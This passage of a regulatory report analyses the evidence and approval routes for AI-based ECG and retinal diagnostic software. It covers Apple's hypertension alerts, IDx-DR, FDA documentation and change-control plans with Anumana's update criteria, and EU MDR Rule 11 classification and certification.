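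The feature's 41.2% sensitivity would be unacceptable in a heart attack detector. Apple had set its goals at only 30% for sensitivity but 90% for specificity, according to PMDA, the Japanese device regulator. These goals suit a feature that runs unprompted on a very large number of watches. At the study's prevalence of 31.4%, 1,000 users would include 314 with hypertension. The watch would notify 129 of them and miss 185, and it would wrongly notify 53 of the other 686. Among users who received no alert, 23% would have hypertension, so not getting an alert is weak reassurance. The feature's sensitivity is higher for more severe disease, at 53.7% for stage 2 hypertension.

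A feature that runs continuously also has repeated chances to give a false alert. If the risk were 7.7% in each 30-day period and independent between periods, 38% of healthy users would receive a false alert within six periods. Apple checked this in a separate two-year study. After adjustment for differences between the two groups, 13.6% of the 187 people without hypertension received an alert over six periods, most of them in the first month. The false alerts evidently cluster in the same people, whose pulse pattern resembles that of hypertension. Because the group was small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 8% to 20%.

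Apple (2025) expects the feature to notify more than a million people with undiagnosed hypertension in its first year. If the study's PPV of 70.9% held, it would also notify about 410,000 people without hypertension. *An Apple (Watch) a Day*, a university commentary in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, warns that worried users could strain health systems with unnecessary visits. Apple recommends that people who are notified log their blood pressure with a cuff for seven days and show a clinician the results at their next visit. This follow-up is cheap and harmless, but it depends on users taking the advice.

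### Software that replaces the specialist's reading

All the ECG products above leave the diagnosis to a clinician or to further tests. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized through De Novo in April 2018, checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist looking at them first. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office take the pictures, and the software's result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months.

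A patient with a negative result from IDx-DR is not tested again for a year, whereas doctors should not rely on a negative result from an ECG notification product, according to its label. Missing a case is therefore more serious for IDx-DR. The accuracy of IDx-DR also depends on whether ordinary office staff can take usable photographs, which a test on stored images from specialists would not show.

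The company therefore ran a prospective trial in the intended setting, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018). The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten sites. Existing staff with no experience in retinal imaging operated the system after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes than those the software used, and an independent reading center graded them without access to the software's output. Every participant was supposed to have this reference assessment, whatever the software found.

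Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them and gave a correct negative result for 556 of the 621 others. After correcting for the extra high-risk patients recruited to the trial, the researchers reported 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the preset targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity went as low as 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could still be below the target. The software gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whose eyes could be graded, an essential figure for a product that works without a specialist.

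A buyer can learn more from IDx-DR's trial than from any of the three hidden-disease studies, even though it had fewer participants, because it tested the camera, staff and software together on the kind of patients they were meant for. EchoNext's 102,219 records give very narrow confidence intervals but include no information about what happens in a clinic after the software flags a patient.

### Predicting the study a claim will need

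The table below is an extrapolation from these authorizations, not an FDA rule, so a developer should confirm its evidence plan with the FDA before collecting data.

The evidence needed for software that looks for dangerously high potassium on dialysis patients' ECGs depends on what the software is meant to do. Blood tests are the reference standard, and hospitals store many results from tests done close to an ECG. If the software only prompts a clinician to order a blood test, the developer can probably run a retrospective study like the one for ECG-Low EF. If it tells patients at home that they can skip the blood test, laypeople will be relying on a negative result to rule out an urgent condition. The developer should then expect to run a prospective study in patients' homes, with a blood test for every participant and a demanding goal for sensitivity.

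| Claim | Urgency | Who acts on the output | Reference test | Study to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a rhythm on a trace | Usually low | Clinician, who can check the trace | Expert labels in existing databases | Standard tests on stored recordings, and a comparison with the predicate |
| Flags hidden disease | Low | Clinician, who orders a scan | Common and harmless, such as an echocardiogram | Retrospective, with thousands of patients at three or more sites |
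| Flags hidden disease | Low | Clinician, who orders further tests | Invasive, so mostly limited to suspected cases | Retrospective, with about a thousand patients, a mixed reference and PPV recalculated for realistic prevalence |
| Detects a heart attack | Minutes | Emergency staff and a cardiologist | Angiography and blood tests | Emergency patients at several centers, compared with current triage, with a high goal for sensitivity |
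| Names a rhythm for a watch wearer | Low | Lay user | Simultaneous 12-lead ECG | Prospective, with hundreds of users, plus tests of their understanding |
| Sends unprompted health alerts | Low | Lay user | Repeated home measurements | Prospective, with about 2,000 users, a high goal for specificity and a long-term check on false alerts |
| Decides on referral without a specialist | Low, but a miss can last a year | Primary care staff | Independent grading of better images | Prospective, in the intended clinics, with ordinary staff and a reference test for every participant |

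## Documenting the software and planning later changes to the model

A clinical study measures how often the finished model is wrong. The non-clinical part of a US submission deals with other problems that can arise once the software is in a hospital. An ECG machine may send a file in an unexpected format, a doctor may overlook an alert, an attacker may get into the network, or the company may replace the model with a new version.

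The special controls for notification software specify much of this file's content. The FDA's decision on Viz HCM also briefly describes what Viz.ai submitted.

### The model and its risks

The file describes the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and the patients it supports. How much else the maker submits depends on the harm a failure could cause. The FDA reviewed Viz HCM at a "moderate" level of concern, one of three levels in its 2005 software guidance. In June 2023 it replaced these with two documentation levels. The higher one, "enhanced", applies if a failure could lead to death or serious injury without safeguards. It calls for a detailed software design, and for test results on individual components as well as the whole program.

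Makers usually organize the risk analysis according to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Anumana's algorithm for low ejection fraction, for example, needs ECGs with 500 samples a second. Suppose a hospital's system sends a ten-second recording with 250 samples a second, and the software reads it as if it had 500. The trace then seems to last five seconds, a heart rate of 70 looks like 140, and every QRS complex looks half as wide as it is. The program doesn't crash, but its answer may be wrong. The maker would analyze this fault as follows:

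1. It traces the chain from fault to harm. The software reports "not detected", the doctor postpones an echocardiogram, and heart failure goes untreated.
2. It estimates the severity and probability of that harm and compares them with limits it set in advance.
3. It reduces the risk, preferring a safer design to a protective measure, and a protective measure to a warning in the manual. Here the software could reject any file that does not have 500 samples a second and return an error.
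4. It checks that the safeguard works and creates no new risk, such as rejecting many good recordings.
5. It weighs the remaining risk against the benefit, and revises the analysis when complaints and other reports come in after launch.

Engineers have to use the clinical study to estimate how often a neural network will miss a patient who has the condition, because they cannot work this out from the code. A weak study therefore also weakens the risk analysis.

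### From requirement to test

A second standard, IEC 62304, sets out the tasks for planning, specifying, designing, coding, testing, releasing and maintaining medical software. Reviewers look above all for traceability. For example, the maker writes the check on the sampling rate as a numbered requirement and links it to the risk it controls, the code that implements it and a test that shows it works. In that test, engineers feed the software a file with 250 samples a second and confirm that it returns an error.

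The 2006 standard and its 2015 amendment contain no rules specific to machine learning. Retraining can change a model's behavior without changing the code, so the maker also has to keep versions of the training data, the labels and the model's weights. Otherwise it may be unable to determine which model produced a disputed result.

The special controls also require the maker to describe how ECG hardware affects performance, how the software checks signal quality, and what protects the output if a user makes a mistake or a component fails. The maker must test the software within the system where it will run. According to the FDA, Viz.ai's testing accounted for differences between ECG machines.

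Anumana extended its algorithm to two more Philips ECG machines, the PageWriter TC50 and TC30, through 510(k) K250652, which the FDA cleared on July 28, 2025. The FDA's documents, which Innolitics reproduces, list only software verification and labeling verification as evidence. Such tests can show that a file arrives intact and that the software processes it correctly, but they would need comparable recordings from old and new machines to show that the machine's own filters leave the model's accuracy unchanged. The public summary gives no accuracy figures for either PageWriter, so a hospital that owns one should ask Anumana for them.

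### Cybersecurity

Viz HCM is a poor guide to the security file. Viz.ai applied in January 2023, and the FDA reviewed its cybersecurity under guidance from 2014. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new submissions since March 29, 2023. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that an attacker could exploit. Most new ECG software fits that description. The maker must provide:

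- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after launch, including a procedure for coordinating their disclosure;
- evidence of processes that keep the device and related systems secure, with regular patches for known weaknesses and faster ones for critical weaknesses;
- a software bill of materials, which lists every commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf component.

Anumana delivers its algorithm as a Docker container, which packages a program with the code libraries it needs. When researchers announce a flaw in one of those libraries, a hospital with the bill of materials can check within minutes whether the product uses that library. A patch that only improves security usually doesn't need a new 510(k), so the maker usually has no regulatory reason to delay it.

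### Viz HCM's usability test

The special controls require a human-factors assessment of whether users might misinterpret the output. Viz.ai first analyzed how people could misuse the product and which tasks mattered most for safety. It then watched 16 representative clinicians work through two scenarios and recorded each task as correct use, a use error, a close call or a difficulty.

The FDA reports no use errors. All 16 participants understood what the flag meant and knew not to base a diagnosis on it. Fifteen acknowledged the flag during the session and went on to review the ECG.

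Sixteen people is a normal size for such a test, since the FDA recommends at least 15 from each distinct group of users. The test is meant to find design faults, and it will almost certainly reveal one that affects half of users. There is a 19% chance (0.9¹⁶) that it will miss a fault that affects one user in ten. Only one clinician did not acknowledge the flag, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 30%. The FDA did not count this as a use error, and its summary does not explain what happened.

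The test also could not reproduce months of routine use. Most of Viz HCM's flags would be false in ordinary use, and doctors who keep seeing false alarms may start to ignore them. Participants in a short session know that someone is watching and are unlikely to be tired of alerts.

### What the label has to tell the user

For notification software, the label must include:

- how the maker tested the software, on which machines and in which patients;
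- the results, the makeup of the training and test groups, and the expected minimum performance;
- known limitations and groups in which the software may work less well;
- a warning not to rule out follow-up because the software found nothing;
- a statement that the output does not replace a full evaluation and may not be enough on its own to justify further testing;
- recording problems that can affect the result, how to interpret it, and the usual follow-up tests;
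- compatible ECG equipment.

In Viz.ai's workflow, the doctor responds to a flag by reviewing the patient's existing records before deciding whether to order imaging. This may explain the statement about further testing, which can seem odd for a product meant to prompt it. A buyer should ask for the full label before signing a contract, since it can contain details that the FDA's public summary omits.

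### The FDA's January 2025 draft on AI software

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on all AI-enabled device software, not just notification software. The guidance covers the product's whole life, from design to use in hospitals.

The FDA asks makers to explain where their training and test recordings came from, how they cleaned them, who labeled them and how they kept the two sets apart. Makers should also show that the data represent the patients who will use the product in the United States. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device center, believes makers must train all AI algorithms on data that reflect the intended population and should validate them in that population.

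To detect bias, the FDA asks for results broken down by sex, age, race, ethnicity and other relevant groups, with confidence intervals. It also asks manufacturers to consider how bias can enter at each stage of development. For example, if a heart-failure clinic uses one brand of ECG machine and the rest of the hospital uses another, a model can learn to recognize the machine instead of the disease.

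**Transparency** means telling users that the product contains AI, what data it takes in, what its output means, and how well it performed and in which patients. The draft includes an example of a "model card", a short standard summary of these facts.

**Monitoring** addresses drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or medical practice change. The FDA suggests that makers plan how to collect performance data after launch, respond to a decline and inform users. Monitoring is hard for notification software because doctors send flagged patients for an echocardiogram but have no reason to send most of the others. A maker can therefore calculate the PPV from hospital records, but not how many cases the software misses. The PPV can also fall simply because the disease has become rarer. To measure sensitivity, a maker would need echocardiograms from a sample of unflagged patients.

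The guidance was still a draft in early December 2026. In its plans for fiscal 2026, the FDA had put the final version on its "B-list" of documents to publish if resources permit. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that on October 1, 2026, the agency moved it to its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Even the final version would not be binding. Applicants can still use the draft as a list of questions that reviewers are likely to ask.

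### Why a retrained model can need a new clearance

A maker must submit a new 510(k) for a major change in intended use, or for any change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness. Retraining can easily qualify, because the new version may miss some patients whom the old version flagged, even if it has the same design and a better average score. For small repairs, the maker usually needs to keep only internal records.

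If every retraining required a new submission, a company might leave an outdated model in hospitals to avoid the work. In December 2022 Congress provided an alternative, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the listed changes without a new submission. The FDA issued guidance on PCCPs for AI in December 2024 and a new final version on August 18, 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). The guidance applies to 510(k), De Novo and PMA submissions.

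In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for making and testing them, and their effects. These correspond to the three parts that FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out in more detail:

1. **The description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the changed device should achieve. "Retrain on ECGs from additional hospitals to raise sensitivity" is a specific change. "Improve the model" is not.
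2. **The modification protocol** gives the method for each change. It covers the handling of data, retraining, the performance test with its pass marks, and the release of the update to users.
3. **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks. Retraining might raise sensitivity but create more false alarms, for example, so the protocol would need a limit for specificity as well.

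The maker must carry out the plan under its quality system, which is its set of procedures for controlling design, production and complaints. It runs the tests, decides whether the new version has passed, and keeps the records. The FDA does not review the results before release, though it can inspect the records later. The approach therefore depends on the maker writing a good protocol and applying it honestly.

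A PCCP can cover both manual updates and automatic retraining. The FDA wants the label to state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan. After an update, the maker should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. In December 2024, the FDA added a section on version control to its final PCCP guidance, according to *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024). Hospitals also need to know which version they are using, because two patients with similar ECGs can get different results if the software was updated between their tests.

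A competitor that cites a device with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA cleared, without any changes made under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

Regulators elsewhere are considering similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for authorities that want to adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. A US plan has no force in the EU, which has its own rules on planned changes.

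### Anumana's plan for its low ejection fraction algorithm

K250652 did more than add two ECG machines. It also gave Anumana a PCCP for updates that improve the algorithm's performance, including its sensitivity or specificity. According to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, each update has to go through these steps:

1. Anumana runs a retrospective study at several centers, using a mixture of old and new data.
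2. It supplements the validation data with at least 20% new data for each update.
3. It compares the point estimates, the single measured values for sensitivity and specificity, with those of the previous version. Neither may be lower.
4. At least one measure must improve, through either a higher point estimate or a higher lower end of its confidence interval.
5. Anumana informs users through a revised label, release notes or other suitable means.

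The new data make it harder to pass by testing many versions on the same recordings. But only 20% of the recordings have to be new, so most can be reused from earlier tests. Anumana also has to keep every test recording out of later training, which gets harder if it trains on data from more hospitals.

The public summary does not give the number of patients or centers in the update studies, their reference standard, or any limits for subgroups. The full plan may contain these details, since the FDA lets makers withhold confidential information from public documents.

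### How chance can decide whether an update passes

Anumana's published criteria compare point estimates without allowing for sampling noise. Suppose the previous version had 85% sensitivity and specificity, and the company tests each new version on 1,000 patients with a low ejection fraction and 10,000 without. To pass, the new version must flag at least 850 of the patients with a low ejection fraction and no more than 1,500 of the others.

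Even if the new version is just as accurate as the old one, the number it flags in the first group will typically differ from 850 by about 11 because the patients are different. It has a roughly even chance of reaching each target, and because the two groups contain different people, it will reach both about one time in four. If it does, it will almost certainly appear to have improved on at least one measure, because the only alternative is an exact tie on both.

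| True accuracy of the new version | Reaches the sensitivity target | Reaches the specificity target | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged: 85% sensitivity, 85% specificity | 52% | 51% | 26% |
| Misses more cases: 84% and 85% | 21% | 51% | 11% |
| Finds more cases: 87% and 85% | 97% | 51% | 49% |
| Better on both: 86% and 86% | 83% | 99.8% | 83% |

The version in the third row would find 20 more of every 1,000 patients with the disease, with no more false alarms. It still fails about half the time, because its specificity has not changed and a result of 8,499 instead of 8,500 would fail. The version in the second row misses ten more patients per 1,000 and passes about one time in nine.

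These figures assume that the old version's results are exact and that all the test patients are new. Reusing old recordings, or running both versions on the same patients, would reduce the noise and make a better model more likely to pass. A version with unchanged accuracy would still have about an even chance of passing on each measure. If Anumana tested four unimproved versions independently, the chance that at least one passed would be about 70%, and the public summary sets no limit on attempts.

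An update that doesn't improve the software does patients little harm, since its accuracy stays the same, but it can mislead buyers. If Anumana compares each version with the previous version's published figures, the published figures can never fall from one update to the next, even when the software has not improved.

The confidence-interval option is weaker still, because adding patients to the test counts as an improvement even if sensitivity stays the same, provided specificity has not fallen. With 850 correct results out of 1,000, sensitivity is 85% and the lower end of the 95% interval is about 82.8%. With 1,020 out of 1,200, sensitivity is still 85%, but the lower end rises to about 83.0%.

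A new version can also meet an overall target while performing worse in one group. Suppose the 1,000 patients with a low ejection fraction are 600 men and 400 women, and the old version finds 85% of each. The new version finds 534 men instead of 510, but 328 women instead of 340. It reaches the sensitivity target because the total rises from 850 to 862, but sensitivity in women drops from 85% to 82%. The FDA advises makers to consider the intended patient groups when they design a plan, but none of Anumana's published pass marks are specific to a patient group.

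A better rule would account for chance explicitly. When AccurKardia compared two versions of its rhythm software, it required the confidence interval to lie within a preset margin. Anumana could test both versions on the same patients, require confidence intervals that exclude a meaningful loss on either measure, and require clear evidence of a gain on one. A version that had not improved would then rarely pass, and a better one would not fail because of a trivial shortfall. This approach would require a larger study.

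### What a plan cannot cover

The FDA authorizes a PCCP only for specific changes that it can assess in advance. A PCCP cannot give the device a new intended use. For example, Anumana could not use its PCCP to claim that a negative result makes an echocardiogram unnecessary, or to make the algorithm detect pulmonary hypertension. Either change would need its own evidence and a new submission. Minor changes that don't require a submission also do not belong in a PCCP.

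A specific plan also excludes changes the maker did not list. Anumana's public summary mentions performance updates but not new ECG machines, so adding another machine would probably require another 510(k), as adding the PageWriters did.

The pass marks also rule out some useful changes. Suppose a new version had 83% sensitivity and 90% specificity, where the old version had 85% for both. Among 1,000 patients, 80 of whom have a low ejection fraction, the new version would find about 66 cases instead of 68 but raise 92 false alarms instead of 138. PPV would rise from 33% to 42%. Many hospitals might prefer that version, but it fails Anumana's test because its sensitivity is lower. The company could still submit it to the FDA separately, because choosing not to use a plan or seeking a new clearance instead is not a violation.

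The maker has to assess any change outside the plan under the ordinary rules. A change that is in the plan will probably need a new submission if the maker has not followed the protocol, for example by releasing an update that had failed the sensitivity test.

Releasing such an update without a required clearance makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded". These are legal terms for a product that a company may not sell across state lines, and they can apply even if the software works well. The FDA can take legal action, including seizing the product or seeking a court order to stop its sale.

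## Classifying and certifying the software under the EU Medical Device Regulation

Under the MDR, a maker classifies its software by applying written rules to its own statement of the product's intended purpose. It cannot look for a matching device type, as it would to choose a US route, because the MDR has no catalogue of them. The MDR has four classes: I (low risk), IIa, IIb and III (high risk). A maker can certify class I software itself, but software in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, which also checks the classification.

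### Rule 11

Rule 11, in Annex VIII of the MDR, covers software. It ranks products by the harm that a wrong decision could cause.

| What the software is for | Possible harm | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Death or irreversible deterioration of health | III |
| Information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Serious deterioration of health, or surgery | IIb |
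| Information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment | Anything less | IIa |
| Monitoring vital signs | Immediate danger if they change | IIb |
| Other monitoring of the body's processes | Anything less | IIa |
| Everything else | Not specified | I |

MDCG 2019-11, the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance, puts a product in the higher classes if a decision based on incorrect output is "reasonably likely" to cause the harm described in the rule. This is narrower than a literal reading, which would put most diagnostic software in class III because almost any missed disease "may cause" a death.

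However, the group applies the phrase about diagnosis and treatment decisions to nearly all software with a medical purpose, including software that estimates the risk of a future disease. Its examples of class I software are an app that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive and an app that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating. The law firm Gleiss Lutz, in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR*, concludes that the current rule leaves virtually no software in class I. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, maintains that some software belongs in class I. It adds that guidance, though not binding, can gain legal weight, because the EU's Court of Justice has referred to an earlier software guideline in a ruling.

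The Medical Device Coordination Group adapted a table from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum to help makers judge the likely harm. The table combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with how much the software's output influences care. Output "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, and "informs" care if it only adds to what the doctor knows.

| Patient's condition | Output diagnoses or treats | Output drives care | Output informs care |
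|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

### Three ECG products under the rule

An algorithm that flags low ejection fraction prompts a doctor to order an echocardiogram, so its output drives care. Its class then depends on whether a weak heart muscle is a critical or a serious condition. A maker could argue that the condition is serious because there is usually time to arrange a scan, which would put the software in class IIa. A notified body could reply that untreated heart failure kills people and that some of the damage is permanent, which points to class IIb.

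The closest example in the guidance supports the notified body. The Medical Device Coordination Group assigns class IIb to an app that analyzes a user's heartbeat and reports abnormalities to a doctor, if the maker intends the information to guide the diagnosis. The group treats the situation as critical, although many irregular heartbeats are not urgent. A maker of software that detects low ejection fraction should therefore plan for class IIb and prepare a careful justification if it wants IIa.

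**Software that detects heart attacks** deals with a critical condition, so it falls in class IIb or III. It belongs in class III if its output counts as a diagnosis. The guidance gives a similar example, image analysis that diagnoses acute stroke so that doctors can decide on treatment. If the software only calls in a cardiologist, who makes the diagnosis, the maker can argue that it drives care and belongs in class IIb. Makers have an incentive to describe their products modestly because a few words in the intended purpose can determine the class.

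**Software that monitors rhythm in intensive care** is in class IIb under the monitoring part of the rule, because heart rate is a vital sign and a dangerous rhythm can kill a patient within minutes. Software that takes similar readings at routine check-ups or at home is in class IIa.

If more than one part of the rules applies, the strictest one determines the product's class. Adding heart attack diagnosis to a class IIb monitor could therefore move the whole product into class III. An automated external defibrillator, including any neural network inside it, is also class III, under a separate rule for machines that both diagnose and treat. It is class III in the US too, but the FDA keeps all notification software in class II, while the EU can divide similar products among three classes.

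### Self-certification under the earlier directive

Until May 26, 2021, these products were governed by the Medical Devices Directive of 1993, which was written with machines in mind. The directive counted software as a powered device. A powered diagnostic device was in class IIa or higher if, for example, it sent energy into the body or allowed "direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital physiological processes". Most other powered devices were in class I.

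An ECG machine clearly met the test for class IIa. But the maker of a program that calculated a risk score from a stored recording could argue that the program did not diagnose directly, place it in class I and sign the declaration of conformity without a notified body. Rule 11 largely ended this practice by basing the class on how people use the information.

Products with valid paperwork under the directive can stay on the market for a transitional period. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains that the EU has extended this period because certification capacity was limited and many makers were unprepared. It now ends on December 31, 2027, or December 31, 2028, depending on the class. Software that was in class I under the directive but needs a notified body under the MDR has the later date, if its maker:

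- signed the declaration of conformity before May 26, 2021;
- applied to a notified body by May 26, 2024, and had a written agreement with it by September 26, 2024;
- has made no significant change to the design or the intended purpose.

The last condition is awkward for machine learning because a change to the algorithm can count as significant. A company that retrains its model may lose the extension and need an MDR certificate before it can sell the new version. The rule protects hospitals from unexamined changes, but it also gives companies a reason to leave an aging model unchanged until 2028.

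A hospital can therefore still buy CE-marked ECG software that no notified body has assessed. The hospital can tell because the mark has no four-digit number beside it.

### The clinical evaluation

Every maker must carry out a clinical evaluation, which is a documented judgment of whether the clinical data support its claims. MDCG 2020-1, the guidance on software, divides the work into three parts. For an algorithm that detects low ejection fraction, they would look like this:

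1. **Valid clinical association.** The maker shows that the output has a real link to the condition. It can use clinical guidelines, published research or its own data. No textbook connects a neural network's score with a weak heart muscle, so the maker depends on studies in which such scores separated patients with the condition from patients without it.
2. **Technical performance.** The maker shows that the software reliably and accurately turns its input into the intended output. The same recording should always produce the same score, on every supported ECG machine, and the software should reject a recording that it cannot read properly.
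3. **Clinical performance.** The maker shows that the output is clinically relevant in the intended patients and in the hands of the intended users. The evidence includes sensitivity, specificity and PPV, with echocardiograms as the reference standard.

A product can succeed on two parts and fail on the third. Suppose a program measures the width of the QRS complex and reports low ejection fraction whenever the complex is wide. A wide complex is associated with a weak heart muscle, and the program may measure the width perfectly. Its clinical performance would still be poor because it would miss the many people with a low ejection fraction whose QRS complex has a normal width.

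For a neural network, the first and third parts overlap because the accuracy study is often also the best evidence that the score is linked to the disease. A flaw in that study, such as leakage between training and test patients, therefore undermines both parts.

The MDR sets no minimum accuracy, and it has no equivalent of the FDA's requirement that makers of notification software test it at three or more sites. The maker decides how much evidence is enough and justifies its decision to the notified body. The evidence may include American data. Tempus, for example, could submit its US study of ECG-Low EF but would have to explain why results from American patients and ECG machines should hold in European hospitals.

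### When existing data are enough

For class IIa and IIb software, a maker can rely on published studies, stored recordings or data from an equivalent device if together they cover the claim, the patients and the setting. A maker can use an archive of ECGs with matching echocardiograms to answer most questions about an algorithm that detects low ejection fraction, but not whether patients at home would record a usable ECG or whether a nurse would interpret the result correctly. If the claim depends on either of these, the maker needs a new clinical investigation, in which it tests the device on human participants under a protocol.

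Class III devices require a clinical investigation by default. The main exceptions are for a modified version of the maker's own device, for equivalence to another company's device, and for some products already sold under the directive. An analysis of stored recordings generally does not count as a clinical investigation because it has no human participants. A heart attack detector's class can therefore determine whether its maker may rely on a retrospective study or must recruit patients in emergency departments.

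An EU maker that proves its device is equivalent to another can use the other device's clinical data as its own evidence, unlike a 510(k) applicant with a predicate. Equivalence is difficult to prove for a neural network. The two devices must match closely in technical, biological and clinical terms, and the maker needs sufficient access to the other device's data. For a class III device, the maker also needs a contract that gives it continuing access to the other company's technical documentation, which few competitors would sign.

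### From quality system to CE mark

Certification usually proceeds in this order:

1. **Quality management system.** The company sets this up, usually under the international standard ISO 13485, and appoints a qualified person to be responsible for regulatory compliance.
2. **Technical documentation.** Much of this file overlaps with a US submission, including the risk analysis, software tests and cybersecurity evidence. The maker adds a point-by-point account of how the device meets Annex I, the clinical evaluation report and a plan for follow-up after launch.
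3. **Application.** The maker chooses a notified body whose designation covers its kind of software. It may not apply to two at once for the same assessment, and it has to disclose earlier applications.
4. **Audit and review.** Auditors inspect the company and check that staff follow the procedures. Reviewers, including people with clinical expertise, examine the technical documentation and ask questions until they are satisfied or refuse.
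5. **Certificate.** It lasts for up to five years and can carry conditions, such as a further study.
6. **Declaration and CE mark.** The maker signs a declaration of conformity, registers the device and puts the CE mark on it with the notified body's number.
7. **Follow-up.** The maker collects performance data and complaints, updates the clinical evaluation and reports serious incidents to the authorities. It updates a safety report at least once a year for class IIb and III devices, and at least every two years for class IIa. The notified body audits the company at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least every five years.

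A device's class affects how much of its documentation the notified body reads. The notified body reviews the full file of every class III device. In the lower classes it reviews a sample, which must include at least one device from each category in class IIa and at least one from each narrower "generic device group" in class IIb. If a start-up has only one product, that product will be reviewed whatever its class. A company with ten similar class IIa algorithms could receive its certificate after the notified body has examined only one or two of them, with the others to follow over the next few years. The FDA, by contrast, makes a decision on each product that needs clearance.

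The maker also chooses and pays its notified body. The FDA charges fees too, but an applicant cannot choose a different regulator. Critics see a conflict of interest in the EU system, since a notified body known for strictness could lose customers. National authorities designate and supervise notified bodies to limit that risk. There were 51 under the MDR by December 2025, according to the European Commission. The Commission also complains of "diverging practices across the EU" and unpredictable timelines, so two similar ECG products may face different questions from different notified bodies.

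### When a changed model has to go back

The MDR has no counterpart to the American PCCP, though the AI Act recognises changes that a maker planned in advance. For a class III device, the notified body that issued the certificate must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For class IIa and IIb devices, the maker must tell the notified body about planned substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices it covers. Their contract normally specifies which software changes need assessment before release.

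For ECG software, the likely outcomes are:

- A security patch that leaves every score unchanged needs internal tests and records, but usually no prior review.
- For a retrained model with the same intended purpose, the maker should expect to submit the change and wait for an answer.
- A new disease, patient group or type of user needs new clinical evidence and an assessment, and may change the class.

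The Medical Device Coordination Group also requires manufacturers to check whether their software is still in the right class after any change to its function, intended use or essential design.

Anumana, for example, can release an update to its low ejection fraction algorithm in the US under its PCCP, but the same update could need a notified body's assessment before release in Europe. The company might then have to support two versions with different accuracy for a while, and the latest US figures would not apply to the version in European hospitals.

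### PMcardio

Powerful Medical, the Slovak company behind the Queen of Hearts software, sells its ECG platform PMcardio in the EU as a class IIb device. That classification fits Rule 11 only if the software's output on heart attacks guides a clinician and does not make the diagnosis. The company describes it that way in its *PM Magazine*, which advertises "AI-powered second opinions" for ECG interpretation.

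The magazine also reports that more than 100,000 health care providers use the software, in settings from emergency departments to rural ambulances. In a rural ambulance, the "second opinion" may be the only expert reading available when the crew decides which hospital to drive to. A missed heart attack there could cause irreversible harm, a criterion for class III under Rule 11. The case for class IIb is stronger if the crew also sends the ECG to a cardiologist.

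The heart attack model has better published evidence than most products of this kind. Herman and colleagues tested it on 3,254 ECGs from 2,222 patients with suspected heart attacks, in a study published in the *European Heart Journal – Digital Health* in 2024. The reference standard was angiography and other clinical data. The software detected 81% of the heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, compared with 33% for the standard ECG criteria. Its specificity was 94%, compared with 98% for the standard criteria. These results may be the basis for the company's advertised "twice the sensitivity".

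The standard criteria could be expected to have low sensitivity, however, because they look for ST elevation and the study counted blocked arteries with or without it. Experts who read the same ECGs detected 73% of the blocked arteries. The software detected eight percentage points more, with slightly more false alarms. Herman is a co-founder of Powerful Medical, so the study is not independent.

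### What the public can read

Powerful Medical chose to publish that study. Disclosure rules in the EU differ greatly from those in the US. EU law does not require the maker of a class IIb diagnostic product to publish its clinical evidence, and the notified body's assessment is confidential.

| What an outsider wants to know | EU, class IIa or IIb software | EU, class III software | FDA summary |
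|---|---|---|---|
| What is the product for? | Certificate and instructions for use | Certificate, instructions and public summary | Yes |
| How accurate was it? | Only what the maker discloses | Public summary of safety and clinical performance | Often, in varying detail |
| Why did the reviewer accept it? | Not public | Mostly not public | Explained for a De Novo, more briefly for a 510(k) |
| Did a reviewer refuse it? | The public database should include refused certificates | The public database should include refused certificates | Normally not public |

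The FDA's decision summary for Viz HCM shows that the software is less sensitive in women. An outsider could not discover such a gap in a class IIb product sold only in Europe unless the maker published it. But some FDA summaries, such as the one for AccurECG 2.0, give no sensitivity figures.

EU rules require more public disclosure of refusals than US rules do. Under the MDR, notified bodies must enter refused, suspended and withdrawn certificates in Eudamed, the EU's device database, where the public can see them. Notified bodies have been required to use the certificate module only since May 2026, so its records are still incomplete.

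A European hospital can get more information by asking the maker. The instructions for use must state the device's performance characteristics and expected clinical benefits. The hospital can also ask for the clinical evaluation report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, though the maker may refuse. An FDA review summary for the same product is a useful substitute if the version and the intended patients match.

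### The proposal to revise the MDR

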